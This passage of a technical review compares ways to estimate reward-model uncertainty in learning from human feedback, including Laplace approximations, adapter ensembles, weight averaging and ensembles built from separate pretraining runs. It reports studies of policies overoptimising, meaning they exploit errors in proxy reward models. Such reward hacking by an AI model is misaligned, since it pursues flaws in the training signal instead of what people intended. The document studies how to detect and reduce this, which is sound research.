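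Yang and colleagues also trained several proxies with different seeds and averaged their scores. This ensemble clearly beat the single unpenalised model, and adding Laplace penalties to it improved the results further. For K members with Laplace variances Λ₁ to Λ_K, the combined variance was

(Λ₁ + … + Λ_K) / K²

This formula gives the variance of the average if the members' errors are independent, which is unlikely because the members share a pretrained checkpoint and a set of labels. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' trained scores. Backbones A and B scored the odd answer 2.0 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives a combined standard deviation of 0.07, but including the disagreement raises it to 1.25. The combined method therefore uses the ensemble only for its average and bases the penalty entirely on the uncertainty around each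 member.

The plain ensemble also used only the average score, so the experiment doesn't compare a Laplace penalty with a penalty on disagreement. It doesn't include a last-layer version either, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from letting the features vary. The paper's conclusion extends the findings to reinforcement learning, but its results cover only best-of-n.

### Ensembles of adapters

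An ensemble of adapters replaces the Gaussian with several separately trained members, each with its own A and B matrices. In the reward-model version from *RewardUQ*, each member also has its own linear head. Training can move each member far from its starting point, so the ensemble isn't limited to a linear approximation around one solution.

Plain adapter ensembles nevertheless tend to agree. With B at zero, the backbone of every member starts out computing the same features, and W₀h remains common to all of them throughout training. The first training step shows how the random starts come into play. For an input h whose loss has gradient g at the matrix's output, a gradient step of size ε leaves A unchanged and produces the correction

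BA = −ε g (Ah)ᵀA

For the input h itself, this correction moves the output by −ε|Ah|² g. If the members also share a head, g is the same for all of them, so they all move in the same direction by different distances. For an unrelated input, at right angles to h, the correction has a random sign and is typically 1/√r as large, or 35% for rank 8. The random starts therefore make the members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but only within the correction, which may be small compared with the pretrained computation.

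Wang and colleagues note that ensemble members are strongly correlated when they start from the same pretrained weights. They trained some ensembles with different starting matrices and the same data order, and others with the same starting matrices and different data orders. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but varying the data order helped more. Stopping early, or penalising departures from the pretrained model's predictions, could eliminate the ensemble's benefit by keeping its members close to the pretrained model.

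Adapters differ more when their random starting values are larger. In tests on image networks, Mühlematter and colleagues chose a starting scale for A ten times the standard one because it combined high accuracy with the lowest calibration error. As with random heads, the developer controls part of the spread through a setting unrelated to the answer.

Ensembles of adapters were more accurate than ensembles of last layers on all six of Wang and colleagues' question sets, scoring 83% against 52% on CommonsenseQA. But the last-layer ensembles had lower calibration error on four sets and equal error on a fifth. Their features came from a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, so the accuracy gap comes mostly from adapting the features. A reward model's heads usually sit on a backbone that has already learned from preferences, and Zhang and colleagues found that adapters had only a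 small advantage over linear heads in that setting.

Training adapters several times also doesn't guarantee enough uncertainty. In the evidence-based comparison by Yang and colleagues, three separately trained adapters reduced the average calibration error from 19.8 to 15.2, while a Laplace approximation over one set of adapters reduced it to 5.1.

### Training adapters to differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, add a term to the training objective that rewards differences between members. They stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and maximise

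(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

The singular values measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction. If five rank-8 members have identical matrices, the stack has only 8 independent directions and the ratio is at most √8, about 2.8. If all 40 rows are independent and equally strong, the ratio reaches √40, about 6.3.

However, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already almost at right angles to each other. For five rank-8 adapters with 4,096 inputs, random starting matrices reach about 99.9% of the maximum ratio. The term therefore has much effect only if training would otherwise make the matrices more similar. It also measures differences between weights and ignores B, so five very different A matrices combined with B = 0 still give five backbones that compute the same features.

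Zhai and colleagues average the members' scores before computing the preference loss, so the loss constrains only the average. If one member scores the correct answer 5 points above the wrong one and another scores it 3 points below, the loss is the same as if both scored it 1 point above. Some of the spread in scores may therefore come from members that fit the comparisons badly on their own, rather than from disagreement among plausible reward models.

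They tested five-member ensembles on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model of about 350 million parameters learned from the labels of a 6-billion-parameter gold model. For dialogue, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned from human preferences. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons were

| Reward model | Full fine-tuning, one model | Plain adapters | Diverse adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
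| Summaries, about 350 million parameters | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Dialogue, 7 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The diversity term added one percentage point for the larger model and nothing for the smaller one. Calibration error fell from 0.496 to 0.485 for the larger model and rose from 0.480 to 0.481 for the smaller. These errors are hard to interpret. The paper bins pairs by the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers. If that difference is signed, almost every bin contains only correct or only incorrect predictions, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is large even for a well-calibrated model.

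During reinforcement learning, uncertainty with plain adapters rose steeply as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good answers from those of overoptimised policies at 50 to 100. With diverse adapters, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range.

Zhai and colleagues then trained policies on the diverse ensemble's mean score, with and without an uncertainty penalty, using four seeds on the summary task. Without the penalty, the gold score rose and then fell substantially. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented the decline, although the policy reached a lower proxy score. This is good evidence that penalising disagreement helps beyond averaging the scores. But they didn't report the gold score for a plain adapter ensemble with the same penalty, so it is unknown how much the diversity term contributed.

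## Fine-tuning the whole network several times from one checkpoint

An adapter limits each ensemble member to a low-rank change. Full fine-tuning removes that limit, so the members can differ at every layer, though their backbones all start from the same weights.

### What differs between members

Developers usually change only the random seed, which sets the reward head's initial weights and the order of the training pairs. Some also resample the pairs for each ensemble member or vary settings such as the learning rate.

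Each member's random head also affects its features. Gradient descent pushes the feature difference z⁺ − z⁻ along the member's own head w, and two random heads with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular. The members' features therefore begin to move apart, but the fine-tuning steps are too few and too small to take them far. Coste and colleagues trained each member for about 1,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas pretraining typically takes many more and much larger steps.

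The shared start matters most where the data leave the answer open. Take backbone A again, with a lower layer that still represents quality q and length l separately:

score = w · ((1 + s)q + (1 + t)l)

Every member starts at s = t = 0. The two answers in each training pair differ by the same amount in q and in l, so each gradient step changes s and t equally, and they stay equal whatever the seed, data order or resample. Every trained member scores the padded answer (q = 0, l = 4) at about 2.0 and the good one (q = 2, l = 1) at about 1.5, so the members barely disagree. The Laplace approximation over an adapter gave the padded answer a standard deviation of 1.48 because its prior allowed s and t to differ. Real networks are less symmetrical, so their members will not agree this closely.

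Evidence from image networks is consistent with this. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of networks on chest X-rays, starting either from the same pretrained weights or from random ones. They compared the networks' features using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the features are identical up to rotation and scale.

| Layers | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned and pretrained | Two trained from random weights |
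|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Last block | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned networks resemble each other more than they resemble the pretrained network they came from, so fine-tuning moved them partly in the same direction. They also make similar mistakes. But they are much less similar in the last block, whose features feed the final layer.

Reward models also keep some of their base models' biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favour text from their own base model, whichever preference data they trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that Llama-based reward models favour words about agency, while Gemma-based ones favour words about communion, or connection with others. Training on more preference data narrowed this gap, but in one family of reward models it was still large after more than 630,000 preferences.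 Those models were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities. The members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint would probably share such a bias.

Still, a change of seed can produce very different models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from one BERT checkpoint. The classifiers differed only in the head's initial weights and the data order. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but some treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words while others relied on its syntax. The two groups occupied separate regions of weight space, with higher loss between them, and further training mostly entrenched the difference. The members of an ensemble drawn from both groups would disagree about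 sentences whose meaning depends on word order.

### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement in such an ensemble is useful. They fine-tuned language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member had a new random final layer and its own resample of the data, in which each comparison was equally likely to count twice or not at all.

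Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the entire network for each ensemble member. Ahmed and colleagues mistakenly describe the members as separate heads on one backbone, perhaps because Gleave and Irving's abstract describes them as differing in the initialisation of their final layer. *RewardUQ* correctly lists the work with ensembles of separately trained reward models. A shared backbone therefore can't explain the negative results that follow.

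Their first experiment was in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which comparisons to label. Up to 4,096 labels, from a pool of 92,858 comparisons, were available for training the 417-million-parameter model. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that seemed most informative. One rule chose the comparison whose predictions varied most across ensemble members, and another used Thompson sampling, which relies on the predictions of a randomly chosen member. A third chose the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50%, regardless of how much the members disagreed. None did significantly better than random choice over five training seeds.

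The test left little room for a gain. Even with the full training set, this model matched only 61.8% of the human labels on test comparisons. The algorithm also had to choose from existing pairs of summaries, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues' system, which did benefit from disagreement, could pick any two of 100 new answers to each prompt.

Gleave and Irving then tested directly whether the uncertainty estimates tracked error. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and used it to label the ensemble's training set, so the true preference probabilities were known. For each test comparison, they computed the variance of the members' probabilities and the error, measured as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data made no significant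 difference, and larger models did modestly better.

Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 could come from reduced sampling noise. A variance estimated from 3 ensemble members has a relative error of about 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but adding members beyond 42 can only remove the remaining sampling noise.

A correlation of 0.36 is also not as bad as it looks, because even perfect uncertainty estimates wouldn't reach 1. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the comparisons and 2 for the other half, and the developer knows which half each comparison belongs to. The rank correlation between the known standard deviation and the size of the actual error is only about 0.35, because many of the more uncertain predictions turn out nearly right by chance. If the standard deviations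 are 1 and 10, it is 0.76. Judging the ensemble's 0.36 would require knowing how much the true uncertainty varied between comparisons.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They didn't test this, which would have required a comparison using several pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues later made that comparison. Gleave and Irving also saw that staying close to a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but removes the diversity that could reduce it further by showing which labels to collect.

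### Gains against overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues had better results with a different use of the ensemble. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a simulation of learning from human feedback. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The proxy models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They trained every member of an ensemble on the same data, including any flipped labels.

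Individual members varied widely under best-of-n, and validation loss didn't predict which would fail. The 44-million-parameter model with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did not. A developer therefore couldn't have used validation loss to pick the best member in advance.

At n = 12,500, the 44-million-parameter ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The plain mean gave roughly the same gains, but with noisy labels its gold score fell at large n. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented this decline.

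Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward model's score, which can mislead because they depend on where the scale's zero is. With the variance penalty, the chosen answer beat a single model's choice on 57.2% of prompts without label noise and 58.2% with it, a much smaller difference than between the score gains of 30% and 75%. The table gives win rates against single models with 25% label noise.

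| Optimisation and proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for most of the advantage over a single model. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, where it adds 7 to 8 points to the win rate. Those win rates have standard deviations of more than 3 points, so the exact split between averaging and the penalty is uncertain.

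The variance among members' scores grew as policies drifted. When a policy was trained on the mean score, the variance almost tripled without label noise and grew about 2.5-fold with it. Under the variance penalty with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. A policy trained to avoid disagreement will produce less of it, so the smaller increase alone doesn't show that the remaining scores were accurate. The gold scores are better evidence, and they improved.

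Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially.

### Why averaging can help when the spread is a poor warning

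Averaging an ensemble's scores cancels errors that differ between members, and the spread of those scores can indicate that a particular score is unreliable. Averaging can help even when the spread doesn't identify unreliable scores.

Write each member's error as a shared part c plus an individual part u, as in the formula of Afrin and Shihab. Suppose that Var(c) = 0.5 and Var(u) = 1 for every answer. The true uncertainty is then the same everywhere, so the spread carries no information about which scores are wrong. Subtracting the true variance would lower every score equally and leave the choice of answer unchanged. Yet averaging still reduces the error:

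| Members | Variance of the average's error | Bound on overrating at n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The last column uses the earlier bound √(2v log n), where v is the variance in the middle column. Five members give most of the possible reduction. Coste and colleagues likewise found little difference between four members and five.

In this situation, a cautious rule such as taking the minimum score can do harm. With five normally distributed scores, the individual errors contribute a variance of 0.2 to the mean but about 0.45 to the minimum, so the minimum is a noisier estimate of quality. A cautious rule helps only if the spread is larger for answers that the ensemble scores too high.

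Gleave and Irving's results are therefore compatible with those of Coste and colleagues. Choosing comparisons by disagreement relies entirely on disagreement indicating likely errors, while best-of-n with the mean score relies entirely on averaging the members' scores. The tests also covered different answers. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on summaries from existing datasets, whereas optimisation searches for answers with unusually high scores, on which members may disagree more.

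### Averaging the weights

If averaging provides much of the benefit, a developer might prefer to average the models themselves and run only one network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, do this by fine-tuning M reward models from a shared pretrained model and taking the mean of each weight:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of networks with unrelated origins usually fails. Suppose one network has two hidden units that compute q and l, in that order, and a head with weights (1, −1). A second network computes them in the opposite order and has head weights (−1, 1). Both give the score q − l. In the averaged network, both hidden units compute (q + l)/2 and both head weights are zero, so every answer scores zero.

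Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint mostly avoid this problem because their hidden units keep corresponding roles. Ramé and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of two fine-tuned reward models and found that the resulting models' accuracy was at least the average of the two original accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Neyshabur and colleagues had found it in fine-tuned image networks, but not in networks trained from scratch, even when these started from identical random weights.

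When the members' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same score as averaging the members' scores, because the score is almost linear in the weights over short distances. The difference grows roughly with the square of the distance. The weights must be close enough to average, but the members must differ enough for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout, and started some runs from different checkpoints of the supervised training that precedes reward modelling. However, they started all members with a head already trained on the frozen features, because a random head can distort the features early in fine-tuning. This removes one of the two sources of diversity that Coste and colleagues used.

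After the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model (WARM) reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble and was more accurate on summaries from new sources. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the runs' scores gives the feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because both the feature and its head weight shrink. A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ordinary ensemble but only 4% in WARM, while a feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence in both. By the same logic, WARM would suppress a good feature that few runs learn.

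In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained against WARM's average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single model. The judge was a large language model that had also produced the training labels, so the result shows how well WARM recovered that model's preferences rather than people's. Averaging ten reward models delayed overoptimisation but didn't improve the best result. WARM also did better than an ordinary ensemble, but that comparison used only two members to limit computation.

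Because WARM produces one score, it has no disagreement to penalise. Its gains are further evidence that combining models helps even without measuring their disagreement. Ramé and colleagues list the lack of an uncertainty estimate as a limitation, along with the inability to combine models from different pretraining runs. They also say that if every model gives long summaries higher scores, the averaged model will probably do so too.

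Ensemble members that are close enough for their weights to be averaged are also limited in what they can disagree about. Juneja and colleagues studied bag-of-words and syntax-based classifiers and found that the loss rises on the line between their weights. Averaging them would therefore produce a worse model, but their disagreement would show that the training data allow two different ways of reading a sentence.

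## Reward models from separate pretraining runs

Every member of a fine-tune ensemble starts from the same pretrained weights, so Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by repeating the pretraining. Their experiment is still the main evidence on how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when its members share a single checkpoint.

### Fifteen pretraining runs and 225 reward models

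They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). T5 is a Google language model that learns by filling in missing spans of web text. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed, and none covered the whole corpus, so each trained on a different part of it. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

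The first task was TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts. The second, helpfulness, used human comparisons of a digital assistant's replies. Half of the 44,000 examples were for the reward models and half for the policy. In the third, the reward model predicted whether a summary was consistent with the news article it summarized. This model was trained on labels for single texts instead of comparisons.

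The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 for the summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for the dialogue. A larger reward model, built on the public T5-XXL checkpoint, scored the results. The table gives accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Reward model | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
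| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |
| T5-XXL evaluator | 79.5 | 71.5 | 92.9 |

A developer who looked only at these accuracies would have little reason to prefer one seed to another.

### How far a model overrates its own choice

The differences appear once a reward model is used to select answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used each model to pick the best of n answers, then scored the chosen answer with the model itself, with models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and with models from other pretraining runs. These are the average scores for TL;DR at 3 billion parameters.

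| n | Selecting model | Same pretraining | Other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 8 | 2.157 | 2.001 | 1.806 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

At n = 1 there is no selection, so the three averages are equal. At n = 64 the selecting model scores its choice 0.532 higher than models from other pretraining runs do, but only 0.250 higher than models from its own checkpoint do, which is 47% of the first gap. The next table gives this share for both preference tasks at the largest n tested. The shares are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

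| Task and size | Selecting model | Same pretraining | Other pretraining | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 27% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 29% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 47% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 36% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 48% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 59% |

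The models from other runs may share some of the selecting model's errors, because they have the same architecture, corpus and preference labels. The true optimism may therefore be larger than 0.532, and the share of it that a fine-tune ensemble detects may be smaller than 47%.

A simple model connects these shares to the variance within and between backbones. Suppose the scores of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with the same spread under every reward model, and that two models' scores have correlation ρ. If the first model's choice leads the average answer by a, the second model gives it an average lead of ρa. The optimism is then (1 − ρ)a, and

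share revealed = (1 − ρ for the same pretraining) / (1 − ρ for other pretraining)

Since a cancels, the share should not depend on n, and it hardly does. In all six settings, the share at n = 2 is within five percentage points of the share at the largest n.

For TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, the selecting model sees a gain of 2.208 over a random answer, models from the same checkpoint see 1.958, and the others see 1.676. The correlations are therefore about 0.89 and 0.76. On this reading, 76% of the variance in scores among answers to a prompt is common to all 25 models. Another 13% changes with the pretraining run and 11% with the fine-tuning seed. The same calculation for each setting gives

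| Task and size | Varies with fine-tuning seed | Varies with pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 6% | 15% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 8% | 19% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 11% | 13% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 8% | 14% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 10% | 11% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 11% | 8% |

The common part includes true quality and every mistake that all the models share. A fine-tune ensemble captures only the part in the middle column. For TL;DR, its standard deviation would on average be about 69% of the standard deviation across both kinds of seed at 3 billion parameters, and about 52% at 220 million.

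### Why the share rises with size

The share revealed rises with model size on both tasks. On TL;DR this is mainly because larger models vary more with the fine-tuning seed. On helpfulness they do too, but the fall in the part that varies with pretraining, from 14% to 8%, contributes more. Sharing a checkpoint also makes two models more likely to pick the same answer, and this effect is smaller, though still considerable, in larger models. With 64 summaries to choose from, two 220-million-parameter models agreed on the best one 58.9% of the time if they came from the same checkpoint and 30.3% if they came from different ones. For 3-billion-parameter models the figures were 43.3% and 26.2%. Chance agreement would be 1.6%.

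The learning rate may explain why larger models vary more with the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues list the same rate for all three sizes on these two tasks, and a rate that suits a small model may move a large one further from its starting point.

There is some evidence that language models in general depend less on their pretraining seed as they get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. These probabilities diverged early in training, when the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest never really did. On rare words, the models differed more at the end of training than before it began. But the largest model tested had only 410 million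 parameters, and the reward models fit the pattern imperfectly. On TL;DR, the part that varies with pretraining was largest at 770 million parameters.

Five runs per size are also few for estimating a trend. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten language models at each of five sizes. Two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest. One such run among five could noticeably inflate the apparent effect of pretraining.

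Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap between the two groups of judges doesn't disappear with scale. On TL;DR it grew from 0.206 at the smallest size to 0.282 at the largest, though on helpfulness it narrowed from 0.229 to 0.134.

Optimisation widens the disagreement between reward models. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, they sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most under weak KL penalties, and was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. In an earlier workshop version of the study, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues report that even best-of-n favours answers on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

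### Choosing answers with five models

If much of the error changes with the pretraining run, averaging over pretraining runs should remove more of it. The researchers compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained checkpoint, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a separate pretraining run. The first three columns of numbers show how often the chosen answer beat one from the initial policy, according to the T5-XXL evaluator. The ensembles used the plain mean, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for helpfulness.

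| Task and size | Single | Fine-tune | Pretrain | Fine-tune gain / pretrain gain | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 21% | 27% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 23% | 29% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 45% | 47% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 38% | 36% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 41% | 48% |
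| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 60% | 59% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in all six settings. The fifth column, also calculated for this report, is the fine-tune ensemble's improvement over a single model divided by the pretrain ensemble's, using the evaluator's average scores. This ratio closely follows the share revealed.

The variance model predicts this match. Let f be the variance from fine-tuning seeds and p the variance from pretraining runs. The part of the error that differs between training runs then has variance

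single model: p + f

fine-tune ensemble of five: p + f/5

pretrain ensemble of five: (p + f)/5

The fine-tune ensemble removes 0.8f and the pretrain ensemble removes 0.8(p + f), so the ratio of their improvements should roughly equal the share revealed, f/(p + f). The shares come from small reward models scoring one another's choices, while the improvements come from a separate evaluator. The agreement between the shares and the ratio of improvements supports the split into two sources of variance, although the evaluator was trained on the same preference data.

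Afrin and Shihab give a formula for the number of independent judges that an ensemble is worth. With J members whose errors have correlation c, it is

J / (1 + (J − 1)c)

For TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, 53% of the variance between training runs comes from pretraining, so c is 0.53 for models that share a checkpoint. Five such models are equivalent to 1.6 independently pretrained ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.9. Errors common to all pretraining runs would make both kinds of ensemble less useful.

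Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a second evaluator to compare answers from the largest models. On TL;DR, it preferred the pretrain ensemble's choices by a statistically significant margin. On helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models. The variance model would predict a small difference there, because helpfulness at 3 billion parameters is the only setting where fine-tuning seeds account for more variance than pretraining.

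On the factual-summary task, ensembles improved reinforcement learning results only slightly, and it hardly mattered whether their members shared a checkpoint. The researchers suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Reinforcement learning under weak and strong penalties

For reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy at each of several values of λ, the weight on the KL penalty. The table gives the evaluator's average score on TL;DR for single models and for ensembles that use the mean. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

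| λ | 770 million: single | Fine-tune | Pretrain | 3 billion: single | Fine-tune | Pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.74 | −0.71 | −0.74 |

The 770-million columns show overoptimisation. When λ falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the policy has more freedom to pursue the reward, yet its score drops with the single model and the fine-tune ensemble. With the pretrain ensemble, the score keeps rising. At 220 million parameters, all three kinds of reward model are overoptimised, but to different degrees. At λ = 0.01, the scores are −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for the fine-tune ensemble and −0.82 for the pretrain ensemble. The differences are even larger for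 the helpfulness policies trained against the smallest models, which score −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22, respectively, at λ = 0.025.

Under strong penalties, the pretrain ensemble's advantage disappears or reverses. At 3 billion parameters and λ = 0.1, the fine-tune ensemble scores 1.073 and the pretrain ensemble 0.964. This reversal is not robust, because with the median in place of the mean, the fine-tune ensemble scores 0.955 and the pretrain ensemble 1.086.

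A formula in Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, helps explain why the rows for large λ look so similar. It gives the gain in any second reward r′ when a policy is optimal for a reward r. If both rewards are normally distributed over the initial policy's answers, the gain reduces to

gain in r′ = Cov(r, r′)/λ

Let r′ be the evaluator's score. The covariance of an ensemble's mean with r′ is the average of its members' covariances with r′, so at a given λ, a single model and both ensembles should bring the same gain on average. The ensembles reach that gain with less KL divergence, because the divergence is Var(r)/(2λ²) and averaging lowers the variance. With the variances estimated above for TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, the fine-tune ensemble needs about 9% less divergence than a single model and the pretrain ensemble about 19%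 less. A comparison at equal λ does not show this benefit. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence instead, pretrain ensembles did better on both preference tasks.

The normal approximation fails when the penalty is weak, because a few answers with large errors dominate. An error of 0.1 in an answer's score multiplies its relative probability under the optimal policy by 1.2 at λ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but the comparison shows why the choice of reward model matters so much more when λ is small.

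The evaluator's scores probably overstate the quality of the policies at small λ. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the initial policy. Pretrain ensembles did at least as well as the alternatives by this measure too, while staying closer to the initial policy.

### The plain mean did as well as a penalty

The best-of-n tests compared four rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation. The mean got the highest evaluator score in nine of the twelve combinations of task, size and ensemble type. The three exceptions were all on TL;DR, where more cautious rules did slightly better for both ensembles at 220 million parameters and for the fine-tune ensemble at 770 million. For the pretrain ensemble at 3 billion, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0%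 with the mean.

No method was clearly best in reinforcement learning. The most informative cases are the smallest reward models under the weakest penalties, where overoptimisation was worst and disagreement between reward models should have been most useful as a warning.

| Ensemble and rule, 220 million parameters | TL;DR, λ = 0.01 | Helpfulness, λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, mean | −1.31 | 0.04 |
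| Fine-tune, mean minus standard deviation | −1.19 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain, mean | −0.82 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain, mean minus standard deviation | −0.96 | 0.64 |

Penalising disagreement helped the fine-tune ensemble a little and hurt the pretrain ensemble. Switching from one checkpoint to five helped far more than either penalty.

These ensembles therefore worked mostly by cancelling errors that differed between members, and much less by identifying doubtful answers. This is consistent with a proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on the ensemble approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward as the ensemble grows. The proof doesn't require a penalty for disagreement between the models. If the models share an error, the policy continues to exploit it.

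This matters for methods that estimate uncertainty around a single trained model. A last-layer Laplace approximation is centred on the trained weights, so its average score is the score the model would have given anyway. Averaging therefore cancels no errors, and any benefit has to come from the penalty, which contributed least here. The evidence against penalties is limited, though, because Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted exactly one standard deviation, estimated from only five scores, and did not tune the multiplier.

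Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about cautious rules, saying that they practically eliminate overoptimisation. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Coste and colleagues found that the mean began to fail only at large n with noisy labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests on T5 models stopped at n = 64. The T5 reward models were also trained on human labels rather than a gold model's labels. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the reward at successive points during a run, when the policy may not yet have exploited the reward model as fully as it could.

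### Beyond T5

The study compares two kinds of ensemble, and every member of both is a fully fine-tuned network. It does not test an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone. The shares of 27% to 59% therefore apply to full fine-tuning from one checkpoint and do not measure the share that varying only the head would reveal.

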